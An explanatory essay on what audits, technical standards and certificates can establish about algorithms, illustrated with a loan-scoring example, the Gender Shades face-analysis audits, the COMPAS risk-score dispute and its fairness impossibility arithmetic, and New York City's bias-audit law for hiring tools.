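# Audits, standards and certification for algorithms: what each can and cannot establish

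## What an audit, a standard and a certificate each claim

Algorithms, broadly meaning systems that process data automatically, now influence who gets a job interview, a mortgage or a visit from a fraud inspector. Law and public opinion set expectations, or norms, for these decisions. For example, hiring software should not discriminate, and a forensic program should give reliable results. Companies and governments use three main instruments to show that an algorithm meets a norm. An audit is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, done so that someone has to answer for the result. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or records to keep. A certificate is a written statement from a certification body that a product or an organisation meets a standard.

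A standard supplies criteria, which are checkable conditions that stand in for norms, such as a minimum ratio between the rates at which a lender approves women and men. An auditor gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria. A certification body puts the result in writing, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and independent. All such procedures, from a company's own declaration to outside inspection, are called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the term as a demonstration that an object fulfils "specified requirements", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Conformity assessment therefore does not cover expectations that nobody has written down.

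Separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates. ISO tells buyers that accreditation is not compulsory for these bodies and that an unaccredited one may still be reputable. A certificate has no legal force of its own. Gaia-X's glossary page *Attestation* reproduces ISO's note that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Legislators can add legal force, as the EU does with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites in the Official Journal. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

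Standards also differ in what they govern. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, distinguishes standards for building algorithms, standards for auditing them, and performance standards against which an auditor can benchmark a system's outputs. A management system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes, such as how it assigns responsibility for risks, but does not set a performance level for the product.

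The phrase "third-party audit" has different meanings in algorithm research and in certification. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, explained in 2023 that in algorithm research, an organisation's own staff carry out first-party audits, its contractors carry out second-party audits, and journalists or researchers who have no contract with it carry out third-party audits. In certification, a third party is any body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user, even if the supplier pays its fee. Researchers can therefore call a consultancy a second-party auditor when certifiers would call it a third party.

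### Four questions and a loan-scoring tool

To see how far an audit or certificate reaches, it helps to ask:

- Which norm is at stake?
- Which criterion stands in for it?
- What evidence did the auditor gather?
- What consequence follows from the result?

Suppose a bank buys a tool that scores loan applicants and recommends approval or refusal. The norm is that the bank should not discriminate by sex. A standard turns this norm into a criterion, such as requiring the tool's impact ratio to be at least 0.8. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. An auditor takes last year's 10,000 applications and counts the tool's recommendations. But loan officers make the final decision, and they overrule the tool more often when it recommends approving a woman.

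| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 6,000 | 4,000 | |
| Recommended by the tool | 3,000 (50%) | 1,720 (43%) | 0.86 |
| Received a loan | 2,850 (47.5%) | 1,290 (32.25%) | 0.68 |

The tool passes with a ratio of 0.86. The auditor's report is correct, and so is the certificate based on it. The bank then advertises "certified fair lending", which the certificate doesn't support, because lending also depends on the officers and the ratio for loans is 0.68. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial unit of analysis as if it were enough to judge the whole. They are writing about developers of the most capable AI models, where an audit might clear the flagship product and miss a riskier internal system, but the same reasoning applies to a bank.

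The chain can also break at other points. If the women who apply are on average more likely to repay than the men, a tool could recommend both sexes at the same rate and still turn away a larger share of reliable women than of reliable men. The criterion would then be a poor stand-in for the norm, even with perfect data. If the supplier retrains the model in March, the ratio of 0.86 describes a version no longer in use. And if the ratio had been 0.7, that result alone would not have obliged the bank to stop using the tool, because any such obligation depends on the law or a contract.

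### Three kinds of claim

A process claim is that a procedure exists or that staff followed it, for example, that the bank has a committee on bias and that it met four times last year. A measurement claim is that a property had a certain value on certain data, such as a ratio of 0.86 on last year's applications. A treatment claim is that people get the treatment the norm requires, for example, that the bank does not discriminate against women.

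Reviewing documents and interviewing staff can support a process claim, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls this a governance audit. A measurement claim requires access to the system, or at least to its inputs and outputs. In the forum's terms, an empirical audit compares inputs with outputs, while a technical audit examines the data, code and model. An empirical audit can reveal a problem but usually not its cause.

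No such method can establish a treatment claim on its own. A result of 0.86 shows that lending is fair only if the criterion captures the norm, last year's applicants resemble this year's, the tool tested is the tool in use, and decisions follow the scores. The British regulators say they care about the whole "decision architecture", including human reviewers, for much the same reason. They are also concerned about how long a result stays valid. Some operators retrain their models weekly or even daily, so earlier performance figures may no longer hold, and a model that learns on each user's device becomes different for every user. The regulators conclude that a certificate may need a time limit, and that it applies only to the uses the auditor examined.

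Procedural compliance, or completing the steps a rule prescribes, differs from substantive accountability, which means answering for the actual effects on people and facing consequences if those effects violate the norm. The AI Now Institute classes audits in general as procedural because they require inspection and documentation where a bright-line rule would forbid something. This is a reasonable description of many audit requirements, but it is less convincing as a claim about audits in principle, since a legislature can penalize a bad measured result just as it can a missing document.

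### Levels of assurance

Financial auditors have had to find ways to tell readers how much confidence an opinion deserves. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international rules for them, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers engagements on matters other than past financial information. The standard's central idea is engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review is materially misstated.

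For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the figures comply with the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, typically relying more on questions to staff and less on testing the company's controls. The auditor then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two. Neither amounts to certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They also cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance they have reached.

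Two details of the standard matter more for algorithms than the levels of assurance. First, the IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported information and a proper measurement under the criteria. Assurance can therefore cover the accuracy of a report, whatever the report reveals. If the only requirement were to calculate and disclose the ratio for loans, a bank that accurately published 0.68 could receive a clean opinion. Second, the IAASB notes that one subject can have several criteria that give different results. For example, a company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved or by repeat purchases. A criterion that is unsuitable for limited assurance is also unsuitable for reasonable assurance, so gathering more evidence does not make it suitable.

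Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea into four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, concentrates on one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, auditors would verify continuously and could detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues judge the upper two levels not yet feasible. A higher level means both a more thorough audit and a wider scope, from a single system up to the whole company, whereas the accountants treat thoroughness and scope separately.

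### Criteria that allow a definite answer

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by staff at the audit firm BABL AI, applies the accountants' model to algorithms and calls the result a "criterion audit". In a criterion audit, an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. The criteria must be verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system has to satisfy to comply, and the auditor must be able to form "an unambiguous opinion" on each one from evidence obtainable during the audit. "The company shall disclose the impact ratio for every disfavoured group" meets this standard, but "The tool shall be fair" does not, because two competent auditors could study the same evidence and disagree. The IAASB similarly holds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

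The framework also calls for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial publication of results. The auditor may test the system directly or review the company's own tests. In a review, the company submits documents and the auditor checks that they are truthful, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation.

Audit criteria that yield definite answers have drawbacks. A ratio is unambiguous only once someone has decided what counts as selection, and the auditor of a hiring tool may have to judge whether interviews or actual hires are the better basis. Experts also disagree about which mathematical definition of fairness to use. The most serious problem is that the conditions that are easiest to verify can have little to do with the norm. An auditor can quickly confirm that a company disclosed its ratios, yet learn little about whether it discriminates. BABL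 AI's staff acknowledge much of this. They write that overly broad requirements have little force and overly restrictive ones turn the audit into a checklist, and that a tool can comply with New York City's hiring law without passing its bias audit. Because their firm sells these audits, these admissions deserve more weight than their list of the method's benefits.

Auditing suits financial accounts better than it suits social norms. A financial audit examines a statement, in money, about a period that has ended, and the auditor can compare it with invoices and bank records. Accounting rules settle beforehand what counts as revenue or debt, but what counts as meeting a non-discrimination requirement is still disputed. Such a requirement also protects future applicants, who do not yet appear in any data set. Readers of a financial audit can look up what each of the four types of opinion means,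 but algorithm auditing has no widely adopted equivalent of these opinions. The rules on financial auditors' independence go back two hundred years, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

The difference is one of degree, because the IAASB wrote its standard for subjects such as sustainability reports and legal compliance, which are also hard to measure. But when a law prescribes the criteria, the standard lets auditors presume they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. This gap matters for social norms because a legislature's poor choice of criterion can pass through a competent audit unquestioned.

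### Audit-washing, and the case for imperfect audits

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that an audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards can be worse than none. It gives false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws, and may deflect attention from harms or even excuse them. They call this audit-washing, by analogy with green-washing, because the company takes credit for work it hasn't done.

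One of their examples is the outside assessment of a company's privacy programme that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a privacy case. The assessment measures whether the company meets its own goals, which is much easier than complying with the law. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against the company in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law.

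Facebook's civil rights audit went wrong for a different reason, which was that it had no standard set in advance and carried no consequences. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned a review led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Her team's 89-page report of July 2020 was severe, and counted the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump among "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and no mechanism existed to make it adopt the rest. Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent and critical.

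Even a flawed audit can narrow the gaps in what different groups know about a system. Developers usually know more than the organisations that deploy it, and those organisations know more than regulators or the people affected. The AI Now Institute, though sceptical of audits, credits those done by outsiders with a pivotal role in galvanising advocacy about AI-related harms. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate more auditing, report that British and American government testers found safety problems in AI models before release and that the developers then addressed them. New York's law, despite its defects, made employers publish figures by sex and race, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) were able to collect and analyse in *Auditing the Audits*. However, the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, points to news coverage that treated the incomplete evaluations behind those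 figures as proof that hiring software is free of bias.

Both arguments can be right about the same audit. The bank's 0.86 might be the first figure anyone outside the bank had seen, and the bank might also use it in a misleading advertisement. Much depends on what the auditor publishes. If the auditor publishes the counts behind the ratio, an outsider could notice that they cover only the tool's recommendations and ask what the loan officers did next. An outsider couldn't discover that gap from a certificate without figures.

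## Two audits by outsiders: face analysis and the COMPAS risk score

Outsiders published two of the best-known audits of commercial algorithms in 2016 and 2018. Journalists at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, examined COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Two researchers examined programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Both audits found that error rates differed by race or skin colour. The makers of the face software released better versions within months. The maker of COMPAS denied that its score was biased, and researchers still disagree about the case ten years later.

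### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold to software developers. A developer sends in a photograph and gets back the label "male" or "female". None of the three companies reported results on a standard test set in its documentation, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The auditors needed only the access any customer had. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm, but no company had commissioned the work.

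The existing test sets were of little use for the question. In IJB-A, a set of 500 public figures released by an American government institute, 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4%, or about 22, were darker-skinned women, too few to give a reliable error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations that tend towards either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set.

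The table gives the share of each group that the programs labelled with the wrong sex in the spring of 2017.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column could reasonably have bought any of these products. Even separate figures for sex and for skin type would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20% for all women and 22% for all darker-skinned people, but 35% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of all mistakes, depending on the program.

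The auditors checked whether poor photographs could explain the pattern, because the portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. They looked at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed both lighter and darker faces. In this group, Microsoft's program mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin, so the zero error rates for lighter-skinned people are less certain, but image quality is still unlikely to explain most of the gap. The audit could not identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies' training data contained too few faces like these women's, and thought that face shape or styles of dress might matter as well as skin colour.

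Nobody had to argue over whether a program that labels faces should work about as well for one group as for another. For nearly every portrait, the auditors could determine the correct label from the politician's name and title. The two gender labels leave out transgender and non-binary people, a simplification the auditors adopted from the products and criticised. A company could also fix the problem without making its product worse for anyone else.

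### What publicity achieved

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, in a paper that did not name the companies, and published the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

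| | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 21 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34 | 17 |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31 |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 23 |

All three named companies had released new versions. Error rates fell overall, and by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women. Amazon mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 23%, while neither made mistakes on lighter-skinned men, a pattern similar to that of the named companies a year earlier.

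This is fairly good evidence that naming a company matters more than publishing a general finding. Amazon and Kairos could read about the problem in the newspapers, and Kairos had commented publicly on the study, yet both still sold products with large gaps. An experiment would give stronger evidence. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies may have been working on new versions before they heard from the auditors. They also knew that the auditors used official portraits, and could have improved on those without improving as much on ordinary pictures.

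No law set a maximum error rate, so the only consequence companies faced was publicity. Publicity worked best where a company could fix the fault quickly and feared comparison with its rivals. IBM's program still mislabelled 17% of darker-skinned women in the second test. IBM had reported 3.5% for the same group on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the answers in which the program was at least 99% confident. An outside audit is useful partly because it counts every company's errors in the same way.

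### Accuracy and police use

Police forces buy face software to recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match means the software identifies photographs of two different people as the same person.

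The differences have not disappeared. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system's false match rate on real photographs was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for white faces, and 2.5 times as high for women as for men. Among seven openly available systems, the rate for the worst-affected group was about three times the rate for the least-affected group. White faces did best on all three sets of real photographs with results reported by group, but the group that did worst varied. The 2018 repairs therefore fixed only a particular function in particular products.

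If a company removed these differences completely, a police force would still choose whose faces to put on its watchlist and where to point its cameras. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes this point about live face recognition in London, where the Metropolitan Police say their system has settings at which differences between groups are not statistically significant. That assurance depends on officers using those settings, and a test with few false matches can easily miss a real difference. Even if the assurance holds everywhere, a force that sends its camera vans mainly to a few neighbourhoods will scan, and sometimes wrongly stop, more of the people who live there.

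Officers can also place too much trust in a match. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police reliance on face recognition. A search of a large photo collection returns the most similar face, even if the culprit isn't in the collection. If police then put that person in a line-up, an honest witness may well pick the look-alike.

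Some people have concluded that police should not use facial recognition however accurate it is, and several American cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, restricted or banned it. In June 2020, after nationwide protests against racism, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use for at least a year and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and regulators, so the audit helped to draw attention to whether police should use the technology at all. That question can't be settled by measuring error rates, since someone who objects to the mass scanning of faces may find a more accurate scanner more worrying.

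### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

Everyone in the COMPAS dispute also agreed on the norm that a risk score should not be biased against Black defendants, but they disagreed about which criterion to use as a proxy for it.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, the company that sold it, calculated the score from a questionnaire and kept the formula secret. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people whom the county had scored before trial, when officials were deciding whom to release. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, which produced errors in about 4% of the cases they checked by hand. They counted anyone arrested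 for a new crime within two years as a reoffender.

Scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies. The results for the Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
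| – of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| – of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| – of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica based its accusation on the first two percentages in each column. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk, while among those who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

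Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion and says that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. The company relied on the last row of the table, which shows that among people rated higher risk, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. This property is called predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS with the closely related criterion of calibration, which requires that Black and white defendants with the same score, say 7, reoffend at the same rate. A judge who reads a score of 7 would want both to hold, since otherwise the same score could indicate a different risk depending on the defendant's race.

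ProPublica replied to the company that this was the view of the people who use the score, and that things looked different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. In the same article, ProPublica mixed up the two views by stating that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those are percentages of the people who did not reoffend. Of the people rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by that measure the score was slightly harsher on white defendants.

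### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take one group of N defendants and define four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk.
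- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated higher risk.

The group contains pN reoffenders, and the score correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them as higher risk. For every PPV correct ratings there are 1 − PPV false alarms, so the number of false alarms is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

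FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction, however the software works. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a score rates higher risk reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and it rates 40% of reoffenders lower risk (FNR = 0.4). The groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
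| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members are correctly rated higher-risk. With the PPV fixed, false alarms rise in proportion to these correct ratings, and they fall on a smaller number of people who did not reoffend. This can produce a false positive rate of 40% in group A and 17% in the other group without any bias in the software.

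In the Broward data, the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which brought more false positives.

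The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect. A better prediction still reduces the damage. If PPV were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates in the example would be 7% and 3%, a much smaller difference in people wrongly flagged, although the ratio between the groups would stay the same. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. ProPublica found that it was right about reoffending 61% of the time, and that only 20% of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one.

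Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time for scores without a cut-off. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) note that researchers on educational and employment tests encountered the same kind of conflict in the 1960s and 1970s. Smola and Smola also extend the result to the requirement that groups receive the same scores overall, which is the idea behind the impact ratios that New York City makes employers publish. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal scores overall, equal error rates, and equal meaning of a given score.

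### Choosing a criterion

An auditor can therefore show that COMPAS meets one criterion and fails another, and can calculate the effects of switching. Chouldechova calculated that to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants while keeping the PPV the same, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The court could instead set a higher cut-off for Black defendants and let the PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. Two people with the same score would then get different ratings because of their race. These options can be compared statistically, but statistics cannot determine which of them is just. Amsterdam's officials later had to make a similar choice for a welfare-fraud model.

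The choice should depend on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, while equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended receive longer sentences on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The difference is the added amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures and a penalty of one extra year, it is about two and a half months.

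This seems a strong reason to care about ProPublica's criterion when a score determines who goes to jail, but Northpointe's criterion is still relevant. A judge who learned that a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 45% risk for another would mentally correct for the difference, which would bring race back into the decision without any record of it.

Smola and Smola prove that for any finite list of fairness criteria, however long, software can pass every check on the list and still fail one that is not on it, whenever the data on two groups differ at all. They count any statistical difference between the groups as unfair, including differences that would trouble nobody. They also show that a well-chosen list leaves less and less room for such failures as it grows. A certificate that lists twelve fairness tests can still be worth more than one that lists two, but it can't honestly be summed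 up as "fair".

### Disputing the data and the decision

The identity takes the base rates as given, but critics of COMPAS have good reasons to question them. ProPublica's data record arrests, while the score is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who count as non-reoffenders may not have been caught.

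If police catch reoffenders in one group more often, the conflict can come entirely from the records. Suppose that 60% of both groups in the example reoffend, but police arrest five out of six reoffenders in Group A and only half of those in Group B. The records will then show base rates of 50% and 30%. An auditor who trusted them would report an unavoidable trade-off between two groups that reoffend at the same rate.

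Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, build on this objection. Economists and computer scientists had argued that fairness constraints make a risk score less accurate and so reduce public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the accuracy lost is accuracy at predicting arrests. Using methods designed to separate cause from correlation, they conclude that the Broward data contain racial bias and that common prediction models trained on the data make it worse. A constraint that removes some of this bias might therefore make a score better at predicting actual crime. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. As they acknowledge, reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so nobody can show that the true base rates are equal, or how far apart they are.

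Researchers have also found faults in the Broward study. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the newsroom had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which inflated the base rates. The false positive and false negative rates should suffer less, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, is less secure. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct parts of the secret formula. The results suggest that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than the journalists had assumed, and may not depend on race once age is treated properly. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, for example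 because someone enters a wrong answer. Such an error could lengthen a defendant's sentence whatever their race, and comparing group averages would not reveal it.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test to run before choosing between fairness criteria. It checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as a person's race. In a university admissions example, the test established this for sex but could not establish it for race. A developer who gets the second result has to reconsider what the algorithm is predicting, and perhaps whether to build it. The test is limited in criminal justice because every available measure of success may come from the same arrest records.

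Base rates can also change in response to a policy. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to obey a rule based on how they expect an algorithm to classify them and what will follow. An authority first adjusts the classifier until its error rates are equal across groups. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups obey at the same rate. Base rates are then equal, and the conflict disappears. But the authority may have to impose different penalties on different groups for the same classification. Income-related fines already work somewhat like this, and many people accept them. Few would accept longer detention for one race than for another on the same score, so the model is more useful for taxes and benefits than for bail.

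Equalising base rates only in the data is a poor substitute. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat otherwise similar applicants.

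Courts could also change what a high score leads to. American federal courts use a different risk score to decide how to supervise and support people after conviction, where a higher rating can bring help instead of punishment. If Broward County had used COMPAS to assign places in a drug treatment programme, the 45% and 23% would have been the shares of people who got help they may not have needed. The serious mistake would have been to overlook people who went on to reoffend, which the same table shows happened to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones.

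## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Some companies bought audits of hiring software before any law required one. HireVue, an American company whose software scores recorded job interviews, hired a small specialist firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue said in a January 2021 press release that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the audit and complained that HireVue was using it as marketing. The audit covered only one use of the software, in tests for people at the start of their careers, and did not examine the analysis of facial expressions that critics objected to most. HireVue said in the same press release that it had dropped that analysis.

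In a voluntary audit, the company decides what the auditor examines and how much the public sees. Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, takes much of that choice away from employers in the city. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, but the city did not enforce it until 5 July.

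### How the law works

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote rules that narrow this phrase. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, if a résumé score makes up 40% of a hiring decision, the law applies when the next most important factor counts for 30%, but not when an interview counts for 50%.

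An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome, but someone still has to pay for the audit, a problem discussed in a later section. The law places these duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors who build and maintain most of the tools, because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere. The law also does not specify what access to data auditors must be given, and some have told researchers that they struggled to get what they needed.

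The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, for each race and ethnicity category on a federal reporting form, and for each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the rate is the share of the group it selects. If the tool only gives scores, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratios. The auditor may leave out any group making up less than 2% of the data.

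The figures normally come from data on real applicants, which the rules call historical data. An auditor may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that are not historical data.

The employer then publishes a summary on its website, including the number of applicants whose sex or race it does not know. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what qualifications the tool assesses, and that they can ask for a different process. The employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant.

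The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. In theory, job seekers will avoid employers with poor results, so employers and vendors will improve their tools to keep applicants.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool screens applications from 1,000 men and 800 women, with these results.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
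| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 360 | 45% | 0.90 |

Most readers of such a table compare the ratio with 0.8. That number comes from federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, the ratio for women is above 0.8.

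The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". One reason is that a ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about three or four times in a hundred. The difference is therefore probably real, although the ratio of 0.90 looks harmless. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and the tool had selected five men and three women, the ratio would be 0.60, but a gap of at least that size would arise by chance about two times in three.

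Whether a hiring tool is lawful depends on more than the size of the gap. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can defend a practice that excludes more people from one group by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, states the test for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A tool with a ratio of 0.7 can be lawful if it does and no equally good method has a smaller effect. Intentional exclusion can make a hiring process unlawful even if the tool's ratio is 0.95.

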